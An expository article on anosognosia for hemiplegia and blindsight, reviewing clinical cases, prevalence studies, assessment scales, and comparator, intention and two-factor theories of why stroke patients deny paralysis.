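# Anosognosia, blindsight and the gap between ability and self-assessment

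## Ability, self-assessment and how the two come apart

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit, caused by brain damage or disease. Neurologists use the word most often for people who deny hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, after a stroke. Other patients are unaware of blindness, deafness, or loss of memory or language. Blindsight is roughly the reverse. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first receives signals from the eyes, respond correctly to things they report not seeing.

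*Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes a 63-year-old man, five weeks after a haemorrhage deep in the right side of his brain. His left arm and leg were completely paralysed, but he had no complaints and could not understand why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked whether his left hand still worked, he took hold of it with his right and shook it hard.

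TN, a patient with blindsight, lost his sight at 52, when two strokes 36 days apart destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walks with a stick and needs another person to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a vision test in which small white circles appeared at 64 positions on a screen and he could not report any of them. Yet patients with blindsight do well above chance when an experimenter makes them guess. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, they can tell an O from an X, judge the orientation of a line and indicate where a stimulus is. Some patients also steer round obstacles in a room.

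### Four combinations of ability and judgement

Competence is what a person or system can do, and it is measured by performance on a task. Self-assessment is what the person or system reports or signals about that competence. The two need separate measurements because high and low competence each occur with both high and low self-assessment.

| | Judged able | Judged unable |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | A healthy person raises an arm and reports having raised it | A patient with blindsight guesses the letter correctly, well above chance, and reports seeing nothing |
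| **Unable** | A patient with a paralysed left hand claims to be able to move it | A patient with a paralysed left arm reports the paralysis |

Losing an ability does not by itself make a person unaware of the loss, so the two patients in the bottom row can have the same paralysis. The study that included the man of 63 also included a woman of 51 whose left arm and leg were just as completely paralysed, and she was fully aware of it.

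Which cell a person belongs in depends partly on what they are asked. Aimola Davies, White and Davies, in *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, retell the case of an 89-year-old woman who, six months after a stroke, rated the strength of her left elbow and hand at zero out of ten and her left leg at two. She still insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if people would let her. She acknowledged the weakness but not that it would stop her climbing stairs. The "able, judged unable" cell has a similar difficulty, since a patient who answers "no" to "did you see it?" may have had a faint experience that the question was too crude to detect. *Seeing without Seeing* discusses this possibility.

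### How a monitor misses a failure

A monitor is any process whose function is to detect that another process has failed. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) describes a common picture of monitoring in which an object level carries out the task and a meta level tracks and corrects the object level.

The brain has more than one monitor for movement. Aimola Davies and colleagues imagine a patient who discovers his paralysis in the ordinary way. When he tries to lift his left arm, vision and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) both indicate that it is still hanging at his side. A comparator, which checks the expected movement against the actual one, detects a mismatch. If he turns his attention to the left, he finds that the arm has not moved, and he may then give up his lifelong belief that it works. This process can fail if input is lost, a monitor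 is damaged, or a signal is not delivered.

The oldest suggested cause is lost input from the arm, which leaves the monitor with nothing to check. Patients do not automatically notice that a sensation is missing. On the discovery theory that Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) summarise in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, they have to infer the loss by observing themselves. Salvato, Casile and colleagues (2025), in *Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness*, tested the link between lost input and denial in 46 people, on average 3.6 days after a right-hemisphere stroke. While the patient's eyes were closed, the examiner placed the affected arm in one of six postures, which the patient then had to describe and copy with the other arm. Poor scores predicted denial of paralysis. However, only seven of the 46 denied paralysis, and Berti and colleagues had earlier found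 patients who denied it without any sensory loss, as well as patients who had lost sensation but did not deny paralysis. Lost input therefore probably contributes in some patients, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

When the monitor is damaged, the evidence still arrives but nothing evaluates it. With a broken comparator, a failed movement would register as successful. Brain-stimulation experiments give independent reason to think that a monitor can fail by itself. Hulbig reports that disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses makes people worse at judging their own accuracy without changing the accuracy itself.

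It is harder to demonstrate that the monitor has worked but its result has not reached belief or speech. The best evidence is behaviour that fits the facts better than the patient's words do. Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* includes an example from transient global amnesia, a sudden and temporary loss of memory. Of 36 patients whom Hainselin and colleagues questioned during an episode, 31 did not report a memory problem when asked. Twenty of them conceded it after failing to recall a story, but the other eleven still did not. Yet something had registered, because the patients were anxious and low in mood. Being in hospital is unlikely to explain all of their worry, since relatives had noticed it outside the hospital too. For paralysis, the title of *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* places the fault in the connections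 between brain systems.

One patient may have several of these faults at once. Langer and Bogousslavsky think this is likely, because each explanation of anosognosia so far fits some patients but not others.

### Dissociations, lesions and the case of neglect

Neuropsychologists separate mechanisms mainly by looking for dissociations. In a single dissociation, a patient has lost one capacity and kept another. This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks, because the lost capacity may be more demanding, so that any sizeable injury would impair it first. A double dissociation, in which other patients show the opposite pattern, rules out that explanation.

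Neglect is a failure to attend to one side of space or of the body, usually the left, after brain damage. It extends to imagined space. In *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation*, eight patients with neglect pictured a map of France and named the towns they could "see". They named a median of 13 towns on the right side of the map and between zero and one on the left. For patients with right-hemisphere damage but no neglect, the medians were 9.5 and 11.5.

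Neglect often accompanies denial of paralysis, but Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, rejects the explanation that patients fail to notice the paralysis because they ignore the left side of the body. Patients go on denying the weakness when an examiner holds the limb up on their right, where they can attend to it. Results for individual patients in the map study partly support this view. A man of 50 overlooked 34 of 40 marks on a cancellation test, a standard test for neglect, but was fully aware of his paralysed arm. The man who shook his left hand overlooked none, though he showed neglect when asked to find the middle of a line, and he neglected his own body. All three patients with signs of anosognosia had the same high score for neglect of the body, while the other five scored zero or one. Eight patients are too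 few to settle the question, but their results show that a dissociation holds between the particular tests used and may disappear when a researcher picks another test of "the same" deficit.

People can also be unaware of the neglect itself. In a study summarised in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, Jehkonen and colleagues examined 57 patients with recent right-hemisphere strokes. Ten were unaware of their neglect but aware of their weakness, and two showed the reverse. This pattern should not occur if there is a single general monitor, so Gainotti concludes that self-monitoring is at least partly specific to each function. However, only two patients showed the reverse pattern, and a single examination could have caught them on an unrepresentative day. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) point out in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor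 Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* that patients with anosognosia fluctuate, answering correctly at one moment and denying the problem a few moments later.

In lesion studies, researchers compare brain scans of patients who have a symptom with scans of otherwise similar patients who lack it. If damage to a region goes with the symptom, then that region, or the fibres running through it, probably contributes to the missing function. The scans don't show what the region contributes, and a stroke rarely damages only one region. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes two studies from 2005 that show how much the results depend on the sample. Karnath and colleagues compared 14 patients who denied their paralysis with 13 who did not, and the groups differed only in damage to the right posterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Berti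 and colleagues compared 17 with 12 and found a wider set of areas, especially the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements.

### Anton, Babinski and the question of motive

Doctors had described such patients for decades before anyone named the condition. Grzybowski and Żołnierz (2021), in *Gabriel Anton (1858–1933)*, credit Carl Wernicke with a report in 1874 and Carl Westphal with another in 1882. In 1885 Constantin von Monakow described two blind patients who did not know that they were blind. Anton, a psychiatrist, gave the fullest early account in 1899, describing three of his own patients, two deaf and one blind from brain damage. He called such patients "mentally blind" to their defects. He had also remarked that some people with hemiplegia who do not know they are paralysed have lost the sense of movement in the limb, which was the first form of the lost-input explanation.

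Joseph Babinski introduced the term "anosognosia" on 11 June 1914, when he presented two women with left hemiplegia to the Neurological Society of Paris. He was careful to say that such patients are unaware, *or seem to be unaware*, of their paralysis. Several colleagues said they had seen similar cases. Babinski also asked whether the condition occurred only with damage to the right hemisphere, and neurologists still debate this.

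At the same meeting he coined a second word, anosodiaphoria, for patients who know that they are paralysed but treat it as minor. A 69-year-old woman in the map study admitted under insistent questioning that her arm did not move well, and added that "anyway I'm not left-handed". *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* places this indifference at the mild end of a range that runs up to outright denial. That seems a mistake if the question is about monitors, because a patient who is merely indifferent has detected, believed and reported the failure, but is not concerned about it.

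Psychological denial is different because the person has, at some level, taken in the bad news and rejects it because it is unbearable. Babinski noticed that some of his patients had for years dreaded the paralysis they now ignored. From the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed this into a theory that patients deny their disability because of earlier personality traits, such as perfectionism. Langer and Bogousslavsky write that the idea dominated the field for more than three decades.

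Denial of paralysis is more common after damage to the right hemisphere, which is hard to explain by motive, since the wish not to be paralysed should be as strong after a stroke on either side. Some of the difference comes from testing, because many patients with left-hemisphere damage cannot speak well enough to express denial. Gainotti argues that testing does not explain all of it, because the difference persists in studies that briefly inactivate one hemisphere by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it. Denial also does not reliably protect people from distress. One comparison that Langer and Bogousslavsky cite found depression equally often in patients with and without anosognosia. Gainotti nevertheless favours a motivational account, drawing on a proposal from Turnbull and Solms that the stroke damages a right-sided system for regulating emotion and leaves the patient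 unable to tolerate the truth. If that is right, the asymmetry is evidence against motive alone but not against motive combined with brain damage. It would also mean that psychological denial and an undelivered signal can look identical to a clinician at the bedside.

### What a spoken denial leaves open

A patient who says "my arm is fine" may have lost the feeling in it, may have a comparator that no longer registers errors, or may know the truth in some form that never gets into words. The statement alone doesn't show which. Many patients also explain themselves, which can influence how the statement is understood. Some claim to have walked to the bathroom a moment ago and to be too tired to show the doctor, which is confabulation, a false account given without intent to deceive. Others admit to "a little problem" and blame a sprain or a cold. Such stories may come from the brain trying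 to make sense of partial information, so they are better evidence of how patients explain the gap between ability and self-assessment than of what causes it.

Patients can act in ways that contradict what they say about their paralysis, in either direction. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who deny their paralysis and act as though they know the arm will not move. Besharati and colleagues describe others who accept the paralysis in conversation and then try to stand up and walk.

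Most research nonetheless begins with what patients say, and grades it on a four-point scale that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986:

- 0: the patient mentions the paralysis in reply to a general question about complaints.
- 1: the patient mentions it only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limbs.
- 2: the patient acknowledges it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, for example by raising the arm and letting it drop to the bed.
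- 3: the patient never acknowledges it.

Many researchers count only scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia. Baier and Karnath explained why in 2005, after examining 128 people with recent strokes. Seventeen scored 1, but sixteen of them had mentioned another symptom first and agreed at once that the limb was weak when asked. Twelve patients, or 9%, scored 2 or 3. Including those who scored 1 would have raised the figure to 23%. Such choices help explain why estimates of how common anosognosia is differ so widely.

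It is doubtful that a score of 2 reflects lost input, even though the patient accepts the paralysis once somebody else supplies the evidence. In an older study by Willanger and colleagues, which Aimola Davies and colleagues describe, eleven of 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes acknowledged the paralysis when they tried to move and failed. These patients had taken in the evidence, but in most of them the acknowledgement did not last. Fourteen more went on denying the paralysis after at least three demonstrations.

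Patients who score 3 also differ from one another. Some admit that they failed to make a particular movement but still deny any paralysis, while others insist that they made it. In Berti and colleagues' interview, the examiner distinguishes them by asking the patient to touch the examiner's hand with the paralysed one and then asking, "Have you done it?" *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* gives one point to a patient who denies the impairment but admits failing to touch the hand, and two points to a patient who does not admit the failure either.

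Both interviews depend on speech, and patients who repeat them can learn the expected answers. Della Sala and colleagues replaced the questions with drawings of actions that need both hands or both legs. Patients use a simple visual scale to rate how well they could perform each action, and the examiner compares their ratings with a caregiver's. Beccherle and colleagues report that 40% of 33 people with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia on this test. Spoken interviews tend to miss the condition in this group.

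## Denial of paralysis and the monitoring of movement

When an examiner asks patients who deny their paralysis to move the paralysed arm, some do nothing and others lift the healthy arm. Either way, Karnath and Baier write in *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*, they may be convinced that they have carried out the request, or may insist more vaguely that the arm works. When asked to clap, they move one hand and make no sound, and some still do not change their minds. Others make excuses, such as the patient who told Nathanson and colleagues in 1952 that walking was possible at home but not in the hospital, where it was slippery.

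Some theories of denial can explain the patients who insist that they clapped, while others can explain only those who admit they did not and offer an excuse.

The mistake is usually confined to the paralysed side. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, asked people with recent right-hemisphere strokes to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could perform everyday actions, such as combing their hair with the left hand or opening a bottle with both. Three days after the stroke, 69% rated themselves too highly before trying, 54% just after trying and 47% a quarter of an hour later. Nobody overrated the healthy right hand. The patients also estimated how many words they could produce in a minute, and their errors on that task were unrelated to how strongly they denied the paralysis.

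### How often patients deny paralysis

Vocat and colleagues screened 337 people with right-hemisphere strokes at two Swiss hospitals over 18 months. They kept the 58 who had a weak or paralysed left arm and were alert enough to test. They scored these patients on Bisiach's scale, on which 2 and 3 count as denial.

| Time after stroke | Patients | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Denial (2 or 3) |
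|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 50% | 18% | 14% | 18% | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 57% | 25% | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| About 6 months | 19 | 89% | 6% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Recovery of arm strength does not fully explain the fall in the first week. Three of the 44 patients had regained almost normal strength by then, but the rate is still only 21% without them. The six-month figure of 5% is much less reliable because it represents one patient out of 19. Only 14 people took part in all three examinations.

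Vocat and colleagues also estimate that about 60% of patients were unaware in the first hours. Nobody examined the patients during those hours, but the researchers asked them a few days later how the stroke began, and only 35% gave an adequate account. Some recalled that both legs had given way, or that they had felt calm and everything was fine. These reports depend on the memory of people who may have been drowsy or confused, and somebody who mistakes the start of a stroke for tiredness has not denied being paralysed. The 60% estimate is best read as a sign that early unawareness is common.

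Published rates of denial of paralysis in acute stroke range from 7% to 77%, but Karnath and Baier report that studies counting only scores of 2 and 3 mostly find rates between 10% and 18%. Timing must also matter, because the rate Vocat and colleagues found with the same cut-off nearly halved within days.

### Counting denial after left-hemisphere strokes

Vocat and colleagues left out left-hemisphere strokes because many of those patients cannot understand the questions or answer them. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, a systematic review published in October 2025, shows how much this practice affects the figures. It covers 25 studies with 640 patients, of whom 145 were never tested for denial, mostly because of language loss. Between 12% and 15% of those tested denied their weakness, depending on which test one counts. The review gives a range of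 3.6% to 50% for the group studies, but the 50% comes from a study of eight people, and the review's table also lists a study with one case among 44 patients (2.3%).

Leaving out patients with language loss lowers the measured rate only if denial is more common among them than among the rest. There is reason to expect this, because a large stroke in the left hemisphere is more likely to damage both language and whatever supports awareness of movement. The patients most likely to be unaware are then also the most likely to be excluded. Suppose 60 of 100 patients can be interviewed and six of them deny their paralysis, which gives a rate of 10%. If 16 of the other 40 are also unaware, the true rate is 22%.

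In 2009, Cocchini and colleagues compared a spoken interview with Della Sala's picture test in 42 patients. The interview was usable with only 20 of them and identified denial in two (10%). The picture test was usable with 30; language problems prevented nine patients from doing it, and three failed its check questions. Of those 30, twelve (40%) overrated themselves enough to count as unaware.

If the 20 people interviewed were all among the 30 who took the picture test, the extra patients could explain the whole rise from 10% to 40% only if all ten of them were unaware. It is more likely that the picture test also detects people who pass an interview, because a patient can admit to a weak arm and still overrate what it can do. The 40% should therefore not be compared with the 32% that Vocat and colleagues found after right-hemisphere damage, since the two figures come from different tests.

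The barbiturate studies are less consistent than the usual summary suggests. In one study, all eight patients remembered the weakness after an injection on the left, and none did after an injection on the right. Of the other studies in the review, one found unawareness in 94% after right-sided injections and 86% after left-sided ones, another found 80% and 59%, and a third found 66% for both sides.

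Some researchers argue that denial after a left-hemisphere stroke occurs mainly in people whose hemispheres have swapped roles. The one case among 44 patients, a right-handed woman whom Baier and colleagues described in 2014, fits this idea well. Her stroke caused severe neglect of the right side but no language loss, and a brain scan showed that she used her right hemisphere to produce sentences. However, ten of the 25 studies in the review did not record patients' handedness, so nobody knows how many of the others were like her. An earlier analysis of 27 studies, which *Error awareness and the insula* cites, found a median rate of denial of 26% after right-hemisphere strokes and 10% after left-hemisphere ones. Denial is probably more common after right-hemisphere strokes, but by less than those medians imply.

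### From intention to mismatch

The most developed explanation of denied paralysis comes from research on how healthy people control their movements. Reaching for a cup involves these steps:

1. The person forms an intention, which sets the desired position of the hand.
2. The motor system works out the commands that the muscles need.
3. A copy of those commands, called an efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts what the movement will feel and look like.
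4. The arm moves, and feedback arrives from the muscles, the skin and the eyes.
5. A comparator checks the feedback against the prediction. The motor system corrects small differences without the person noticing, while a large difference reaches awareness.

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, argue that when people move, they ordinarily experience the predicted movement rather than the feedback from it. In an experiment by Libet, people reported that they started moving about 80 milliseconds before they actually did, when there was no feedback to report. Fourneret and Jeannerod hid people's hands as they drew and distorted the line they saw on a screen. To keep the line straight, the participants had to move their hands well off course, but they believed they had moved straight ahead.

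Many amputees feel at first that they can move the missing limb. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that this is because the brain still issues commands and the forward model still predicts movement from them. Since no movement follows, the forward model gradually adjusts, and this feeling often fades.

This could go wrong after a stroke. For example, suppose someone tries to reach 30 cm with a paralysed arm and can notice only a difference of more than 5 cm. These figures are invented.

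| Condition | Predicted | Movement registered | Difference found | What the person experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy arm, slightly short reach | 30 cm | 28 cm | 2 cm | The arm moved (true) |
| Paralysed arm, feedback arrives | 30 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm | The arm failed to move (true) |
| Paralysed arm, no feedback, prediction stands in | 30 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm | The arm moved (false) |
| Paralysed arm, damaged comparator | 30 cm | 0 cm | None | The arm moved (false) |
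| Paralysed arm, threshold raised to 40 cm | 30 cm | 0 cm | 30 cm, ignored | The arm moved (false) |
| Paralysed arm, no intention | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | Nothing happened and nothing went wrong |

Feedback need not disappear altogether for the prediction to take over. The brain has no direct access to the position of the arm and has to estimate it from both sources. One simple way to write this is

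estimated movement = *w* × sensed movement + (1 − *w*) × predicted movement,

where *w* is the weight given to feedback, between 0 and 1. With a paralysed arm the sensed movement is 0 cm. If *w* is 1, the estimate is 0 cm and the failure is obvious. If *w* is 0, the estimate is 30 cm. But if *w* is 0.1, the estimate is already 27 cm, only 3 cm short of the prediction, and the person notices nothing.

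The last four rows of the table correspond to published theories. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed the missing feedback in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action* (2000), suggesting that the stroke might have destroyed the areas that receive the feedback or that neglect might lead the patient to ignore it. Berti and her colleagues place the damage in the comparator. Preston and Newport suggest a raised threshold. Heilman proposed the oldest of the four theories, the missing intention, in 1991.

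### Whether patients still intend to move

In Heilman's theory, the comparator works normally but has no expected movement to compare with the actual one. A patient who never forms the intention to lift the arm does not expect it to rise, and is no more surprised by its stillness than a healthy person sitting with folded hands. This can explain why a patient fails to notice the paralysis. The theory's main weakness, as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010) point out in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, is that it is hard to see how someone who never intended to clap could feel that they had clapped.

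The evidence for Heilman's theory came from a muscle recording. When a healthy person squeezes with one hand, the chest muscles on both sides contract. In 1994, Gold and colleagues asked a patient with denial to squeeze a grip meter. Both muscles contracted when he used his good hand, but neither did when he was asked to use the weak one, as though he had not tried. In the comparison group, both muscles contracted whichever hand people used. Berti and colleagues later objected that the patient could apparently squeeze the meter a little with his weak hand, so he was not completely paralysed and the diagnosis was doubtful.

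Later recordings had the opposite result. Hildebrandt and Zieger found muscle activity in the paralysed arm of a 59-year-old woman when she tried to use it or imagined using it, although the arm never moved and she continued to deny the paralysis. In 2007 Berti and colleagues recorded from a muscle at the back of the neck that normally contracts on the same side as a reaching arm. They tested one patient who denied being paralysed, one who knew about the paralysis and one healthy person. The left muscle contracted in all three when they were asked to reach with the left arm.

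Adair and colleagues studied four people who had become unaware of a paralysis during barbiturate injections before epilepsy surgery. Three became more aware of the weakness when asked to try to move the arm, which fits Heilman's view that the problem is a missing intention to move. The fourth realised only after also seeing that the arm had not moved. But trying to move is not generally enough, or the ordinary bedside examination would cure denial. Over half of the patients in Lausanne and Geneva still overrated their left hands immediately after an attempt.

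Most of these studies involve a single patient, and a muscle twitch is an indirect sign of an intention. In 2009, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis tested planning itself. They showed people pictures of a wooden handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. The two hands are mirror images, so the way a patient grasped a real handle with the healthy hand showed how the paralysed hand would have to grasp it. Eight patients with denial predicted the grip of the paralysed hand correctly about 80% of the time. Ten paralysed patients without denial did equally well, and 22 healthy people did better. Patients with denial can therefore work out a movement of the paralysed arm, though doing so in answer to a question is not the same as intending to make the movement.

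### A rubber hand that stays still

In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) varied patients' intention to move while keeping the visual evidence the same. They tested eight paralysed patients, four of whom denied their paralysis. Each patient saw a lifelike rubber hand in place of the paralysed left one and took it for their own. In some trials the patient was to move the hand, in others the patient expected the experimenter to move it, and in the rest nobody was supposed to. The experimenters either moved the rubber hand or kept it still, then asked whether the left hand had moved.

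In the important trials, the rubber hand did not move. Patients with denial tended to say that it had moved if they had been told to move it themselves, but correctly reported that it had stayed still if they had expected the experimenter to move it. Patients without denial never said that it had moved, whatever they had been told.

The study's small size limits how precisely one can state the result. The reported statistic, U = 16, is the highest a Mann–Whitney test can give with four people in each group, and it means that every patient with denial scored above every patient without it. The reported probability of less than 0.001 looks too small for eight people, because complete separation in that direction would occur by chance once in 70 times.

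Even so, the results are difficult to reconcile with several theories. Neglect cannot explain why these patients missed the still hand, because they saw it well enough when someone else was supposed to move it. They also noticed when the experimenter failed to make an expected movement, so they had not lost a general ability to detect contradictions. And a patient with no intentions should have answered the same way in every condition. The results fit the idea that the patient's own prediction overrides what the patient sees, but they do not show why, since a damaged comparator and a raised threshold would produce the same answers.

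### Drawing with a hand that cannot move

In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012) found a way to test for intentions without asking patients about them. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the plan for the other. If a patient really plans to draw circles with a paralysed left hand, the right hand's lines should bulge too.

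The researchers tested three patients with denial, five paralysed patients without it, ten healthy people and two patients with motor neglect, who are not paralysed but rarely use the left hand, even in tasks that need both. All wore blindfolds and drew vertical lines with the right hand in three conditions: using that hand alone, while drawing circles with the left, and while only imagining drawing circles with the left. Each condition had six 12-second trials. A tablet recorded how far the right hand strayed from a vertical line.

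In the healthy people, the lines became more oval when the left hand drew circles (P = 0.001). The same happened in the patients with denial (P = 0.004), although their left hands did not move, and each of the three showed the effect clearly. The paralysed patients who knew about their paralysis showed no sign of it (P = 0.9), and neither did the two with motor neglect. Imagining the circles made no reliable difference in any group, so the patients with denial must have been doing more than picturing the movement.

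This is strong evidence against Heilman's theory for these three patients, because it shows that they intended and planned the movement, which are the early steps of the sequence. It does not test the later steps, because the two sets of commands can interfere without any comparison with feedback. The direction of cause is also uncertain. The patients may deny the paralysis because they still plan movements and experience the plans as actions. Or they may keep planning because they believe the arm works, while patients who know it is paralysed have stopped trying. Garbarini and colleagues tested the aware patients 25 to 60 days after their strokes, and suggest that by then the patients' motor systems may have learned that the arm was useless.

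Missing feedback does not easily explain the beliefs of two of the three patients, AB and FG, though the paper does not discuss this at length. Tests found no loss of proprioception in either patient. With a blindfold on, proprioception was their main source of information about the left hand, and it should have indicated that the hand was still. Yet after the trials they rated its drawing at 3 and 4 out of 4. Missing feedback could account for the belief of the third patient, CI, who had lost almost all feeling on the left side.

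The larger Swiss sample suggests the same division. Three days after the stroke, loss of proprioception was the best single predictor of how severe the denial was. But eight patients with the worst possible proprioception score volunteered that they were paralysed, and one patient who denied it made no errors on the proprioception test. Some unawareness was present in 14 of 18 patients who had both severe neglect and severe loss of proprioception, in 8 of 16 who had one of the two, and in 2 of 14 who had neither. These counts seem to include people who scored 1 on the scale, as only 16 of the 50 patients scored 2 or 3. This pattern would fit if the brain can use one source of feedback when another fails, but also if larger strokes simply make all of these problems more likely.

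### Broken comparators and raised thresholds

Preston and Newport (2014), in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, argue that the comparator in these patients is not broken, mainly because most patients recover within weeks, which would be strange if the stroke had destroyed it. They propose that the difference between prediction and feedback has to be much larger than usual before these patients notice it. The threshold for noticing has to be higher than the ordinary noise in the motor system, or people would constantly disown their own slightly inaccurate movements. If brain damage makes the system noisier, the threshold might rise so far that patients don't notice even a complete failure to move.

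They tested part of this idea on 22 healthy people, who reached for targets while holding a robotic handle. A mirror hid the hand, and a white dot showed where it was going. In one session they added noise to 80 practice reaches by turning the dot's path 2 to 10 degrees to the left or right at random. In the other session the dot followed the hand exactly. After each practice the participants made 56 reaches with the path turned by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees, and said each time whether they or the computer had controlled the dot.

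After noisy practice, participants attributed 68.7% of the movements to themselves, compared with 62.9% after accurate practice (P = 0.008), but their reaching was no less accurate. Since the random turns to the left and right cancelled out, the motor system had nothing systematic to learn. Noisy practice seems instead to have changed which movements people accepted as their own.

An increase of six percentage points in healthy students and other volunteers is a much weaker effect than believing that a motionless arm has moved. Participants usually recognised that the computer had caused a turn of 12 degrees. The increase was also about the same at every angle, including when the dot was accurate, so noisy practice may have made people readier to answer "me" without changing how they experienced the movement. The experiment shows that the threshold for reporting a mismatch can shift, but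 not whether it can shift far enough to hide a paralysis.

A patient known as GG, who denied his left-sided paralysis and was also poor at noticing errors made with his healthy right arm, gives the theory more direct support. When Preston and Newport distorted what he saw of his right hand as it reached, he made crude corrections, including large second movements, but never reported that anything was wrong. His brain must have registered the errors in order to correct them, which rules out a completely broken comparator in his case. It leaves open whether the threshold was too high or the result did not reach the systems that form beliefs. GG may be unusual, since nobody in the Swiss study overrated the right hand.

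The argument from recovery is weaker than it looks, because a comparator could stop working and start again without any change in its threshold. A stroke temporarily disables tissue around the area it kills and can disturb distant regions connected to that area. Vocat and colleagues think this is why denial is so common in the first days and then fades.

### Where the damage lies

Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, linked denial of paralysis to damage in regions that help to produce movement. The main ones were areas 6 and 44 in the premotor cortex, but area 4, which sends commands to the muscles, and the somatosensory cortex, which receives sensory signals from the body, were also involved. They inferred that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that carries it out. If so, one injury could damage both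 an ability and the monitoring of it, which is called a shared-cause failure.

The inference fits Gainotti's view that monitoring is partly specific to each function. It would also explain why some patients deny that an arm is paralysed but admit that a leg is. Vocat and colleagues offer some support, because they found no significant relation between awareness of paralysis and awareness of neglect. But the correlations were positive (0.34 after a week and 0.57 after six months) and the samples were small, so the researchers could easily have missed a real connection.

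Karnath and colleagues (2005) instead linked denial to damage in the posterior insula. They matched the patients with and without denial for lesion size, severity of weakness, and the frequency of neglect, sensory loss and visual problems, so the region is less likely to have stood out merely because patients with denial had larger strokes or more neglect.

The insula may have a role other than monitoring movement. In a later sample of 79 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, Baier and Karnath found that 11 of the 12 who denied their weakness also felt that the limb was not theirs, and nobody else in the sample did. Karnath and Baier therefore connect the insula with the sense of owning one's body as well as with the sense of causing one's actions. But *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who disowned a paralysed limb without denying the paralysis.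 Their damage was mostly deep in the brain and spared most of the regions that Berti and colleagues had linked to denial.

Timing may reconcile some of these findings. Vocat and colleagues found that denial in the first three days was associated with damage to the insula, mainly its front part, and to nearby deep structures. Denial that was still present after a week was also associated with damage to the premotor cortex and several other regions, including the hippocampus and amygdala, which are important for memory and emotion. Damage to the insula might be enough to cause denial while the surrounding tissue is not working, but wider damage might be needed for it to last. The three patients in the drawing experiment do not fully fit this explanation. All had damage to the posterior insula and were still in denial four to nine weeks after their strokes, but only CI had damage to the premotor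 cortex.

None of these maps can show by itself that movement and its monitoring depend on the same brain areas. The middle cerebral artery supplies the motor and premotor cortex, the somatosensory cortex and the insula, so a blockage often damages several of them together. Even if the insula did all the monitoring and the premotor cortex did none, strokes large enough to reach the insula would still tend to damage the premotor cortex, and a comparison of patients with and without denial could link both areas to denial. Matching patients for lesion size only reduces this problem, because two lesions of equal volume can follow different branches of the artery.

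Scans are also too coarse to show whether planning and monitoring use the same circuits. Even a cubic millimetre of cortex contains many thousands of neurons, so the two circuits could lie side by side in area 6 and share no cells, yet one stroke could destroy both. A lesion may also cut fibres that connect other regions and only pass through the damaged one.

The behavioural experiments test the idea better, and they count against its strongest version. If the same cells planned and checked a movement, patients who could no longer check their movements should also be unable to plan them, yet the patients with denial in the drawing experiment still planned. Hulbig concludes from this preserved planning and lost awareness that self-monitoring works independently of the systems for action. That conclusion is too strong. Berti and colleagues' patients typically kept the supplementary motor area,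 a neighbouring region that helps to form intentions, so one part of a shared network could have continued planning after another part had stopped checking. Settling the matter would require disturbing a single small region and finding that the planning and checking of the same movement fail together.

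## Why evidence of paralysis does not correct the belief, and what sometimes does

A faulty comparator could explain why a patient believes that the left arm rose a moment ago, but not why the belief persists despite later evidence of paralysis. Doctors and relatives tell these patients that they are paralysed. The patients also fall more often than other people with strokes, as Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) point out in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*. A person could learn of a paralysis from such evidence without comparing a predicted movement with an actual one.

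### Two faults, or evidence that carries too little weight

Martin Davies, Anne Aimola Davies and Max Coltheart proposed in 2005 that denial requires two faults. One creates a false impression, such as that the arm has moved or that nothing is wrong with it. Lost sensation, neglect or a damaged comparator could each cause this impression. The other stops the patient from rejecting the impression when evidence contradicts it. On this two-factor theory, people who have lost all feeling in a paralyzed arm but can still evaluate evidence should realize fairly soon that they cannot move it. That may describe the eight Swiss patients who knew they were paralyzed despite very poor proprioception.

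*The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a similar proposal by Patrik Vuilleumier, in which lost sensation, neglect or phantom feelings combine with a fault in the systems that form beliefs and check them against experience.

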